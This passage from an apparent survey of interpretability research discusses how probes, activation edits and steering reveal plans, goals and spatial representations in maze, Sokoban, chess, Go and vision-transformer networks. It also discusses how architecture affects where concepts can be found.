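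The researchers replied that by "motivation" they meant whatever part of the network's computation draws the mouse towards a place that normally contains cheese. They argued that any motive has to be built from simpler operations that are not motives themselves, and that a record of the cheese's location can be one of them. They also argued that the channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 42, for instance, affects the mouse in a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55, so each channel may trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

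Under the first reply, part of the dispute is about definitions. The objector accepted that motives reduce to simpler operations, but expected that editing beliefs would give poor control over a more capable agent, whose plans could depend on its beliefs in complicated ways. The researchers agreed. The second reply is a claim about the network, which researchers could test by working out how later layers use each channel.

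Another experiment by Mini and colleagues favours the belief reading. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and took the difference between the two sets of activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and in many mazes, though not all, the mouse behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had no effect. The vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A general desire for cheese should not depend on position, so the subtraction probably removes the network's information about where the cheese is. Researchers later applied the same method to language models.

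A similar vector for the top-right corner is a better candidate for a motive. It often works in other mazes, and adding it draws the mouse further into the corner. But Mini and colleagues computed it by comparing a maze that has an open path to the extreme corner with one that doesn't, so it might only encode that such a path exists.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a useful way to understand the disagreement. Philosophers mainly explain an internal state's content by the information it carries about the world or by how the system uses it. The cheese channels fit both explanations well, because they track the cheese and influence the mouse's moves. But a belief and a goal can have the same content. Chalmers notes that probing suits belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals, at least without independent information about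 them.

The maze agent's behavior can't show whether an edited channel holds a belief about where the cheese is or a goal of reaching that square. The agent's only learned response to cheese is to approach it, so either edit would send it to the same place. A mouse trained to approach cheese when the walls are blue and avoid it when they are red could help distinguish the two. If writing a false location into a channel attracted the mouse in blue mazes and repelled it in red ones, the channel would be recording where the cheese is, and the decision to approach or avoid it would be made elsewhere in the network. If the edit attracted the mouse in both, the channel would look more like a goal.

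Even a perfect map of an object's location does not show what the agent values about it. If an agent has learned to reach a red cross, for example, a map of red things and a map of crosses would look identical in its training mazes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, separate such possibilities by offering convolutional maze agents a choice between two objects. They trained 108 agents, some on one goal and some on two in succession, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

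Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. Brown and Young learned all this from behaviour, without reading activations. A well-chosen pair of objects can be more informative about an agent's goal than a map.

### From a map to a move

To move the mouse, the network has to turn locations into a choice of direction. Another researcher found traces of this step in the last convolutional layer of the cheese network by comparing two mazes that differ by one wall. The path to the cheese starts upwards in one maze and to the right in the other. Rotating both gives eight mazes. The sum of channel 121 over all its locations was above 35 in the two mazes where the mouse should go up, and at most 10.4 in the other six.

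The layer still has a grid, but the researcher found no spatial pattern in the channel beyond high values near the mouse. The total of the channel's values is what matters, so probing each location for a fact about the matching square would use the wrong unit of analysis.

Channel 73 plays the same role for "right" and is easy to mislabel. The researcher selected decision squares where the channel's sum was above 30. With the cheese in its training region, the path to the cheese led right in 98 per cent of these cases, and the mouse went right in 98 per cent. With the cheese elsewhere, the path led right in only 33 per cent, but the mouse still went right in 98 per cent. The channel therefore goes with the mouse's next move, whether or not that move leads to cheese. The results from training mazes alone would also have fitted the label "the cheese is to the right".

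The researcher also set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, so going up was seldom useful. The mouse then found the cheese in 52 per cent of mazes, up from 40 per cent. So the channel does influence the mouse's moves, and in these mazes it was mostly harmful.

### Several targets in the same channels

A network that has only one kind of object to find can have channels that do little but track it. A master's student at the University of Cape Town studied an agent with more targets and summarised the results in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* (2026). The agent has to collect up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on the way to a gem. Its network has 5 convolutional layers instead of 15.

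The student put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the average activation of each channel as the agent walked. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, at different levels. The activation curves for different objects rose and fell almost together, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third layer and 0.931 in the fourth. A sparse autoencoder reproduced this pattern rather than separating the objects into features of their own. Only the first layer had channels that specialised in one object, including five that detected blue keys with over 90 per cent accuracy.

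The maps in these later layers also looked different from the cheese maps. Activation was strongly negative over the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, activation around that object rose to nearly zero. Over one episode, the average activation of channel 18 in the fourth layer rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

To test whether the agent uses these regions, the student set the activations in three arms of a cross-shaped maze to zero, as if the agent had finished there. The agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the student shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, regardless of which objects were in them. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough for this. The result fits better with the student's description of the negative values as marking places worth visiting than with the student's other description, that they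 suppress future objectives. If they suppressed an objective, removing them should have made that arm more attractive.

A much cruder edit also changed the target. In a maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time, but adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer made it take the green key first 94 per cent of the time. The student's explanation is that activations are less negative late in a game, so raising them all imitates a stage where the blue key is already gone. That does not explain why subtracting 5.8 sent the agent to the red key in 52 per cent of runs. The zeroing test is stronger evidence about the normal mechanism because zero is within the usual range of activations, whereas the uniform shift puts the network in states it does not normally reach.

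The two networks differ in depth and training levels as well as in their number of goals, so comparing them doesn't establish that several goals lead to shared channels and a single goal to dedicated ones. The evidence is also limited because most of the detailed results on the key-collecting agent come from one saved version of one network.

Linear probes could still identify the object the agent had to collect next, with 99.3 per cent accuracy in the third layer. This is weaker evidence of a stored goal than it sounds, because the order is fixed, so the next object can be inferred from which keys are left. *Searching for Goals* compares such probes with a raw-input baseline, using a transformer agent that receives symbols and plays Craftax, a survival game inspired by Minecraft. Probes on the agent's activations predicted likely goals accurately, but so did probes on the raw observation,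 and steering with the probes' vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked better. For example, after a copy of the agent was trained further to hunt cows, transferring 1 per cent or less of the copy's weights was enough to make the original hunt them as well as the copy did. This agent differs from the maze agents in its input, architecture and game, so it is unclear from the failed probes which of these made its goals harder to find.

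## Does the ease come from pixels or from a network that keeps the grid?

Four things could make a grid player easy to probe:

- Its input is a picture.
- Its layers keep the shape of the board.
- The rules of its game act locally, so what happens on a square depends mostly on the squares around it.
- It applies one set of weights at every square.

Layers that keep the board's shape and share their weights across squares make facts about individual squares much easier to look for, even when the input isn't a picture. They don't guarantee that each location in a layer represents the matching square.

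### How a layer keeps or loses the board

A 3-wide kernel passes information one square per layer, so a box can affect an area up to $2n+1$ squares wide after $n$ layers. It takes seven layers for one corner of an 8 × 8 board to affect the opposite corner. A Sokoban agent with nine layers of computation per move could therefore combine information from the whole board even without its pooling shortcut.

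Information can travel that far, but keeping a fact about a square at the matching location takes the fewest layers. Storing the fact five squares away would take five layers, and bringing it back would take five more. Skip connections strengthen the tendency to keep facts in place. In a residual network, or ResNet, each block adds its result to its own input, so whatever a location holds reaches the same location in the next block unless something cancels it.

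Padding, the border of zeros around a layer, stops the grid from shrinking. Without it, 3-wide kernels reduce an 8-wide layer to 6, then 4, then 2. The zeros also mark the edge of the board, because a kernel that overlaps them produces different sums from one in the middle. Guez and colleagues gave their agents this information directly, in an extra channel with ones along the boundary and zeros inside.

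A kernel of even width needs an odd number of padding columns to preserve the board's width, so one side gets more padding than the other. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied begins with 4-wide kernels, which need three extra columns to keep a 10-wide board 10 wide. The uneven padding may explain some of the channels that are offset by one square.

A step of two squares leaves one location for every four squares. This doesn't necessarily lose information, because that location may use different channels for the upper left square and the lower right one. A researcher could still probe for each square, but would need four sets of probe weights instead of one.

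Pooling discards more positional information. Max pooling over a 2 × 2 block keeps the largest of the four values but not its position within the block. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over the board, so a channel with a single spike at (3,4) gives the same number as one with the same spike at (6,2).

Even so, position can survive global pooling, which removes the grid. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a convolutional network to name the cell. The network ended in global average pooling, yet it was right every time on 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 grids. In a second network, the researchers shuffled the pooled channels at random, and accuracy fell to 78.8, 37.8 and 21.4 per cent. Shuffling reduced accuracy much less when the task was to recognise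 the object in the photograph. Evidently, different channels in the first network were active for different positions. Its training rewarded it for encoding position, which an agent's training might not do.

Flattening turns an 8 × 8 × 32 block into a list of 2,048 numbers, each of which still corresponds to a known square and channel. The fully connected layer that usually follows loses this correspondence. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum of the numbers from all the squares, so the architecture doesn't tie any output to a particular part of the board.

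Convolution has one more useful property, called translation equivariance. If $T$ shifts the board by one square and $f$ is a layer, then

$$f(Tx) = T f(x).$$

Shifting the board shifts the layer's output by the same amount. Suppose a certain pattern across the 32 channels at (3,4) means that a box there will go right. If the whole situation moves one square to the right, the same pattern appears at (3,5), and the same probe weights detect it. A network with separate weights for every location could use unrelated patterns at the two squares, and a researcher would have to learn each pattern separately.

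The equation is exact only away from the edges. In the agent that Bush and colleagues trained, the pooling shortcut also breaks it. The shortcut computes 2,048 outputs, one per channel and location, from the 64 means and maxima. This takes 131,072 weights in each layer, and they differ from square to square. A single probe for all squares still worked, so the sharing doesn't have to be perfect.

### The cost of not knowing where to look

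The two properties reduce the number of probe weights by different amounts. For the Sokoban agent, the one-location probe that serves all squares has 160 weights, five for each of 32 activations. If each square needs its own probe, the total is 64 × 160 = 10,240 weights. If the researcher also doesn't know where the network stores the fact, each probe needs all 2,048 of the layer's activations as input, and the total rises to 64 × 5 × 2,048 = 655,360.

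| Each probe takes in | One probe for all squares? | Total weights |
|---|---|---|
| One location | Yes | 160 |
| One location | No | 10,240 |
| The whole layer | No | 655,360 |

Knowing the place divides the count by 64, and sharing the weights divides it by 64 again.

The difficulty in fitting 655,360 weights is the small amount of data for each one, not the computation. The shared probe has about 42,600 labelled squares per weight. A whole-layer probe for one square has 10,240 weights and only one label per board position. With about 106,600 positions, that is roughly ten labels per weight. Many of those positions come from neighbouring steps of the same episode, and on most squares the label is nearly always "never".

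A high score would also mean less, because the probe could combine clues from many squares that the network never combined. Edits would be less precise, because adding the probe's weights to the activations may change all 2,048 of them instead of 32.

The large search can still succeed. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that in one Sudoku transformer, 729 linear probes, one for each combination of cell and digit, recovered every cell's candidate digits from a single token.

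### Symbols, coloured squares and pictures

Bush and colleagues gave their Sokoban agent the board as an 8 × 8 × 7 array. Each square has seven numbers, one for every state it can be in, such as a wall or a box on a target. The number for its current state is 1 and the rest are 0, so the agent never receives a colour. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied receives red, green and blue values. Both networks store their plans square by square, so pixel input isn't required for this.

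The second input is barely a picture, though, because it has only one pixel per square. The colour is just another code for what the square contains, and there are no outlines or shapes to recognise. The first two convolutional layers include no nonlinear step, so together they compute a weighted sum over a small patch of the board.

The maze agent takes a pixel image as input, but its cheese channels match the maze only coarsely. If anything, the image made the match worse here, because the network had to convert pixels into larger units.

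Nobody seems to have trained the same agent on pictures and on symbols of the same game and then compared the probes. The two Sokoban networks also differ in board size and length of training, so a modest effect of pixels in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

Agents can learn about their surroundings without pixels or a grid-shaped network. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents that navigate without vision and build implicit maps in a memory that has no spatial layout. With a grid-shaped layer, the researchers would have known where to look for the maps.

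Networks that take pixels as input can differ in where they hold the content. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) probes two networks that simulate Atari games from their screens. IRIS converts each frame into tokens and passes them to a transformer. A linear probe already explained 83 per cent of the variation in the ball's position at the token stage, and the transformer raised this only to 85 per cent. DIAMOND narrows the image to a small bottleneck and widens it again, and it holds the abstract state of the game mainly at the bottleneck. These are simulators rather than agents, but they show how much the right layer to probe can depend on the architecture when the input is the same kind of picture.

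### Rules that fit the kernel

Sokoban suits a convolutional network unusually well because a push moves a box by one square, and a 3-wide kernel can move an activation by one square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network builds its plans by moving activations in this way. Some kernels first place activations beside boxes and targets. Others, which they call plan extension kernels, continue the path one square further in the same direction or around a corner. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a path meets an obstacle, a negative activation stops it, and the same kernels carry the negative value back along the path, erasing its last few steps.

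A plan that grows one square at a time will naturally lie on the squares it describes. Because the network applies the same kernels at every square, the procedure isn't tied to one board size. The network was trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied its plan extension kernels by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable.

This close fit between rules and kernels could be the real reason Sokoban plans are so easy to find. A second game gives the idea some support. Bush and colleagues trained the same architecture, DRC(3,3), on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a 13 × 13 maze while ghosts chase it. The layers again had one location per square, but the researchers found little evidence of Agent Approach Direction, one of the two concepts that had worked so well in Sokoban.

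They had more success after limiting the concept to the next 16 steps. A one-location probe could then predict whether the agent would step on a square. Predicting the direction as well was harder, and using a 3 × 3 patch helped a great deal. Bush and colleagues leave open whether the network spreads the direction over several locations or stores only which squares the agent will visit. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because a nine-location probe can often infer the direction if the network stores which neighbouring squares the agent will also visit.

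Mini PacMan's rules are less local than Sokoban's. The ghosts search the maze for a route to the agent, so a distant wall can affect their next step, and eating a single pill makes all of them flee. Bush and colleagues suggest a different reason for the weaker results. The agent seemed to plan towards a particular pill or edible ghost, however far away, so a label with a fixed limit of 16 steps matched its plan only roughly. If they are right, the network still kept the grid, and the results were weaker because the researchers were looking for the wrong concept.

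### Networks without recurrence, convolution or a grid

Bush and colleagues also trained a 24-block ResNet on Sokoban. It has no memory between steps, no pooling and no change of resolution. One-location probes still found both concepts at the matching squares. Probe scores rose until about block 10 for Box Push Direction and about block 16 for Agent Approach Direction, then declined. Steering with the probes' weights, multiplied by four, worked very well at the first block, even though probes were more accurate at later blocks.

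A network can therefore store a plan on the grid without recurrence or a pooling shortcut. The ResNet still has both a full-sized grid and shared convolutional weights, so we cannot use it to separate their effects.

Chess extends the comparison to a game where a rook can cross the whole board in one move. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine, and its policy network, which proposes moves, is a 15-layer transformer. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) explains that the network treats each of the 64 squares as one position in its input sequence. Every square therefore keeps its own vector without any convolution, and researchers can patch activations one square at a time. Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes heads that move it from the target square of the third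 move in a sequence of moves to the target square of the first.

Leela's transformer shares its weights across positions, as a convolution does. It also computes each move's score from only two final vectors, one for the square the piece leaves and one for the square it reaches. Training therefore encourages the network to keep what matters about a square in that square's vector. This doesn't require small kernels or short-range rules.

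There is much less evidence for networks that drop the grid. Bush and colleagues treat local storage as an assumption to be made separately for each agent. They think it may hold for convolutional agents that play Atari games. They consider it unlikely for agents built from fully connected layers, such as those that control simulated robots, where a probe would have to take all of a layer's activations as input. They did not test this.

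Guez and colleagues came close to having the right set of networks for such a test. They trained several architectures on the same Sokoban levels:

| Architecture | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| LSTM with a one-dimensional memory | 5% | 74% |

The last network learned slowly but eventually solved three-quarters of the levels, so it must represent a lot about boxes and walls. But Guez and colleagues measured only how well the networks played. No published study seems to have trained convolutional, fully connected and transformer agents on the same grid task and probed each for the same concepts.

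Without a grid, the effect of editing a concept can be hard to interpret. In a 2026 blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao describes an agent that plays the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The agent's convolutional layers reduce a 5 × 5 board to 64 numbers before passing them to its memory. Cao added a probe's direction for "dish" to the agent's activations during play. The team's score fell by 20 points, but Cao could not tell why, because the edit didn't specify which dish was involved, where it was or who was holding it.

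The missing grid may not be the whole explanation, since the concept "dish" didn't specify a square. The 64 numbers might still distinguish a dish in one corner from a dish in another, and Cao proposes using a sparse autoencoder to look for such features. Editing also proved difficult in an earlier experiment in the same post, even though that agent's memory had a grid. A probe could predict which of three corridors the agent's partner would take, with a macro F1 of 0.90 by the fifth step, but adding the probe's direction did not redirect the agent.

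### How the network produces its answer

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from image classification. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNets with vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually computes its answer from one extra token, called the class token.

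The researchers took the activations at one position in the last block and measured how closely they resembled each patch of the input. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), starts with two tables. One records how similar each pair of images is according to the activations, and the other does the same for the patch. If $K'$ and $L'$ are the two tables after centring, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K', L' \rangle}{\lVert K' \rVert\,\lVert L' \rVert}.$$

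A score of 1 means the tables are the same up to scale, so the activations and the patch group the images the same way.

In the transformer, positions away from the edge resembled their own patch most, while in the ResNet, a location resembled patches across a broad area. The convolutional network therefore kept location less well than the transformer, the opposite of what one might expect from the Sokoban results.

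Part of the explanation is that the ResNet averages all its locations before it classifies the image, so training pushes every location to represent the whole image. When Raghu and colleagues trained a vision transformer with the same averaging step and no class token, its positions also became much less tied to their patches. Their ResNet also shrinks the image in stages, unlike the one that plays Sokoban.

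This suggests a fifth possible cause alongside the original four. The Sokoban agents flatten their last grid and give every location its own weights, and Leela scores a move from two squares. Neither averages the squares together before choosing a move. That may help preserve facts about individual squares, although nobody appears to have tested it by changing only the last step of a game agent.

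Raghu and colleagues also found that transformers can learn local processing from data, whereas convolution builds it in through small kernels. In the lowest layers of transformers trained on a very large set of images, some attention heads concentrated on nearby patches and others took in the whole image. With a smaller training set, the larger models didn't learn to attend locally in those layers.

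### Positions that stop describing their patch

A vision transformer keeps one position per patch from the first layer to the last, but some of those positions end up holding information other than their patch's content. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2 per cent of the patch tokens in a large model called DINOv2 had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers tended to appear in uniform background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

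Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary and outlier tokens. The probes identified a patch's exact position in the image 41.7 per cent of the time from ordinary tokens, but only 22.8 per cent of the time from outliers. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but far better for classifying the whole image. A classifier given one ordinary token identified the type of aircraft in 17.1 per cent of photographs, compared with 79.1 per cent for a classifier given one outlier token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses tokens that would otherwise carry little information to store global information.

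This failure is easy to miss when probing patch by patch, because the grid looks intact and a shared probe works at most positions. But at a few positions in the emptiest parts of the image, the activations mostly encode information about the whole image.

To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few blank tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch. In models trained with registers, the outliers disappeared. With DINOv2, a method that finds objects from the patch tokens then improved from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent on one set of images, although with another model, OpenCLIP, it got slightly worse. Registers may also make a model harder to interpret. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that if the class token draws mainly on the registers, its attention to the patches no longer shows where in the image the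 answer came from.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) replicates the main finding, but not in every model. In the largest DINOv2 model, the gap in position accuracy was even larger than in the original study, at 45.5 per cent for ordinary tokens and 7.6 for outliers. Several smaller models also had outliers. In two of these, outliers were clearly worse for reconstructing pixels, but position accuracy was low for all tokens and hardly differed between the two groups. The pattern reversed in PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid in stages. There, position could be predicted perfectly from outliers, which were worse than ordinary tokens for classifying the image.

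Global information can also reach every patch. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that a model's last layer mixed the tokens so thoroughly that a single patch was enough to classify an average of 75.75 per cent of images correctly. Raghu and colleagues had found that single patches classified images poorly in models with a class token, so the amount of mixing seems to vary between models.

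Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced the outliers to an earlier step. In each layer, every patch can draw information from the class token, which summarises the image. In a simplified model, every patch gives the class token at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention in every layer. The largest distance between a patch's vector and the class token's vector, relative to the length of the class token's vector, is then multiplied by at most $1 - \varepsilon/2$ per layer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, at most 35 per cent of the original relative distance remains after ten layers.

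The order of events in a real model fits this account. In a DINOv2 model, the patches that later became outliers drew heavily on the class token around layers 13 to 15, and their vectors grew sharply only from about layer 17. Ma and colleagues then capped the attention that patches could give to the class token, and lower caps produced shorter outlier vectors. Blocking this attention completely reduced the outliers' average length from 523 to 124, while ordinary background patches changed only from 54 to 49. Direct access to a global summary is therefore a major cause of the outliers, but probably not the only one, because they remained more than twice as long as background patches.

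The Sokoban networks have a similar route in their pooling shortcut, and global facts spread through it. Taufeeque and colleagues found four channels that repeat the agent's next move at every square of the board, so even the activations at an empty corner include information about what the agent will do elsewhere. But these facts are in separate channels, and the channels for box paths remain readable at the same locations.

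## Are concepts that belong to no square as easy to find in game agents?

A game agent can hold facts that belong to no single square. For example, the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied stores copies of the agent's next move all over the board. Probing game agents for such global concepts changes the kind of concept but keeps the simulator and usually the grid, so if these concepts are harder to find than concepts tied to a square, language cannot be the reason.

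### A map of arrows is not a list of moves

Bush and colleagues made this comparison within a single Sokoban agent. The agent might have planned by keeping a list of actions, such as "left, left, up, right", so they trained linear probes to predict its action 1 to 10 steps ahead. No square corresponds to "the action in four steps", so each probe used all 2,048 activations in a layer. With five possible actions (four moves and standing still), each probe had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a one-location probe. Yet these probes were only slightly more accurate than baseline probes on the raw board.

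Part of the contrast with the square-level results comes from the baseline, which here received all 64 squares instead of one square or a small patch. The whole board reveals a lot about where the agent can go. The whole-layer probes also had only about ten labels per weight.

Even with unlimited data, a linear probe would struggle to turn a map of moves by square into a list of moves by time step. Suppose the agent is on square A or square B and has one of two plans. The first plan is to move right from A and down from B, and the second is to move down from A and right from B. The next move depends on the combination of position and plan. The probe's weighted sum adds one fixed amount for the position and another for the plan, so it cannot be right in all four cases. The network could compute the combination itself and store the result, but it would have to do this separately for each future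 step.

The map also leaves out some of the order in which the agent will act. If arrows lead from two boxes to two targets, Box Push Direction doesn't show which box the agent will push first. Bush and colleagues point out that it is usually unclear which of the planned paths the agent will take next. If the agent will cross a square twice, Agent Approach Direction records only the first crossing. The short-term and long-term channels in the other Sokoban network add only rough timing.

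Bush and colleagues conclude that their agent does not plan by forming a list of actions, but the evidence supports this only for lists that a linear probe could read. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses a stricter score, which counts a prediction only if it gets all of the next five actions right. Agents with an explicit planning procedure were easier to interpret. A DRC agent's hidden state might contain a plan, or it might just be easier to learn from than the raw board.

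### Tying a future move to squares

The chess network Leela gives a better result for a future move, with a probe designed to combine information from two squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the target is the third move of a puzzle's solution, counting both players' moves. The probe starts from the square $t_1$ where the first move ends and scores every square $y$ as the place where the third move might end:

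$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

Here $h_y$ is the vector at square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe can represent combinations that a weighted sum cannot, because it multiplies the vectors at two squares. The probe was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

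Patching suggests that Leela uses this information. Replacing the layer 10 activations at the third move's destination reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Excluding the first move's destination and the squares where the researchers had altered the position, the most influential other square had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

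These figures come from favourable cases, since the researchers kept only difficult puzzles with a single best line that Leela solves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but this varies greatly with the position.

The Sokoban and chess experiments differ in too many ways to show which kind of agent stores future moves more clearly. But the chess result shows that a fact about the future can be easy to find when the researcher can rewrite it as a relation between squares. The researcher can rewrite "the action in four steps" this way only if they already know the route.

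### Finding a partner's corridor without changing the agent's course

Another agent's intention is further removed from the board. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained agents to spread out over landmarks in a two-dimensional world. A linear decoder could predict from one agent's hidden layers which landmark each of the others would end up covering. Some of these predictions may have been easy because the agents had developed preferences for particular landmarks.

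In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao gave two agents a 9 × 7 grid with three corridors. Each agent knows which corridor leads to its own goal but is never told its partner's corridor, and they are penalized for colliding at an entrance. The agents use a modified DRC(3,3) that preserves the grid. A linear probe for the partner's corridor had a macro F1 of 0.344 at step zero, about chance, and 0.903 by step five.

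This rise is weak evidence that the agent represents an intention. By step five the partner has had time to walk towards its corridor, so its position alone may reveal where it is going. Cao did not compare the probe with one trained on the raw board, which would show how much the network adds to what the board already reveals.

Cao then took the probe's direction for a corridor, scaled it to the size of the cell state and added it to the cell state during an episode. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next action but did not change its longer-term course. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large.

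Cao's explanation is geometric. The direction that best predicts the partner's corridor need not be one that later computation uses, which was probably also the trouble with the Sokoban probes for the agent's movement. The network may also spread the information over many weakly correlated dimensions. Cao expects this problem to be worse for intentions than for single moves because an intention is further from the computation that selects an action. But Cao did not measure which directions the policy uses, and there are at least three other possible explanations:

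- **The edit may not have lasted.** Bush and colleagues kept repeating their edits as the episode went on. Cao measured a shift at the step of injection, and if the edit was made only once, the next observation of the partner could have corrected it.
- **The edit may have been in the wrong place.** The partner's corridor belongs to no square, so the concept itself doesn't determine which of the 63 locations should receive the vector.
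- **There may have been nothing to change.** An agent whose goal is on the left should usually go left whether its partner is heading for the centre or the right. A perfect edit would then leave its course as it was.

The third possibility makes the failed edit especially hard to interpret. A better test would use moments when the two agents are about to reach the same entrance. If the agent normally waits, an edit towards a different corridor should make it walk on and collide.

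Cao also worries that the decoded intention could come from the agents sharing one set of weights rather than from one agent observing the other. But sharing weights does not give an agent access to its partner's activations, and the chance-level score at step zero suggests that the private goal did not leak. At most, a shared policy may make the partner easier to predict. A square-level version of the concept, "will the partner step on this square?", would tie each edit to a particular square, but Cao deliberately chose the more abstract version to prepare for Overcooked, where single squares mean less.

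Goals can be readable from a model's activations even when the training data doesn't label them. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a six-layer transformer on records of goal-directed behaviour in a gridworld. Linear probes could recover the current subgoal from the transformer's residual stream, although they performed worse after more than 100,000 training steps. So a search for a concept may fail because of the point in training at which the researcher looked.

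### A global edit that works

Leela provides a counterexample to the idea that global concepts resist editing. Its intermediate layers sometimes favour the winning move in a puzzle, only for the last layers to replace it with a safer one. The researchers behind *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* suspected that a general preference for safety was responsible. They took concepts such as king safety from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with handwritten rules for scoring a position. For each layer $\ell$, they then calculated how much its preferred moves would change a concept's score $c$:

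$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr].$$

Here $s$ is the current position, $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of that move when the network's output step is applied to layer $\ell$. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured safe ones.

The researchers steered the network using a gradient rather than a probe. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the concept's score under the network's final move probabilities. When they pushed the layer 13 activations against the gradient for the concept of concern about the opponent's threats, the network solved 519 more puzzles out of 10,000 and failed 129 it had solved before. On a separate set of puzzles whose solutions had appeared in an intermediate layer and then disappeared, the same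 edit recovered 71.7 per cent.

This fits Cao's explanation, because a gradient follows the directions that later layers use, but it doesn't confirm the explanation, because the chess experiment also had a single correct move to aim for. The researchers chose the direction for its effect on the output, so its success is evidence that a preference for safety influences play, but not that Leela stores "the opponent's threats" along that direction.

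### Go terms without a definition

A simulator can record what an agent did, and Stockfish can score a king's safety, but many of the terms Go players use have no comparable program to measure them. *Sente*, for instance, means roughly having the initiative, and "good shape" is a judgement about how well a group of stones fits together.

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used people's comments on Go games as labels. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed move by move for other players. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. For each of 30 common Go terms, they labelled a position "yes" if its comment contained the term and "no" otherwise. For four simpler patterns (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls), they also wrote rules that a program could check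 on the board. A wall, for example, is a row or column of at least four adjacent stones of the same colour.

They probed every layer of two networks, one trained to imitate human games and one trained by reinforcement learning. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Label | Imitation network | Reinforcement learning network |
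|---|---|---|
| Four patterns, by rule (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| All 30 terms, by comment (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Pincer", by comment | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Wall", by comment | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| "Eye", by comment | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Cut", by comment | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| "Sente", by comment | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Walls, eyes and cuts are the most informative rows because they have both kinds of label. Their scores in the two networks average 0.67 and 0.71 with labels from comments. With labels from rules, they must average at least 0.96 and 0.98, since ladders had by far the lowest score of the four patterns. The networks are the same in both cases, so they can hardly account for most of the gap. Tomlin and colleagues attribute it largely to noisy labels, because reviewers often leave out an obvious eye or mention a pattern that never occurred in the game. What is being labeled may also matter, since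 the rules for cuts and ladders pick out particular squares, whereas a comment applies to a whole position.

So the score of 0.63 for *sente* doesn't show that the network lacks the concept. "Eye" does only slightly better when scored by comment, although the networks represent eyes well. High scores can mislead too. "Opponents", one of 60 ordinary words used as controls, scored 0.85 and 0.89, better than nearly all the Go terms, probably because it often appears alongside some of them. Still, Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words overall, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from one with random weights.

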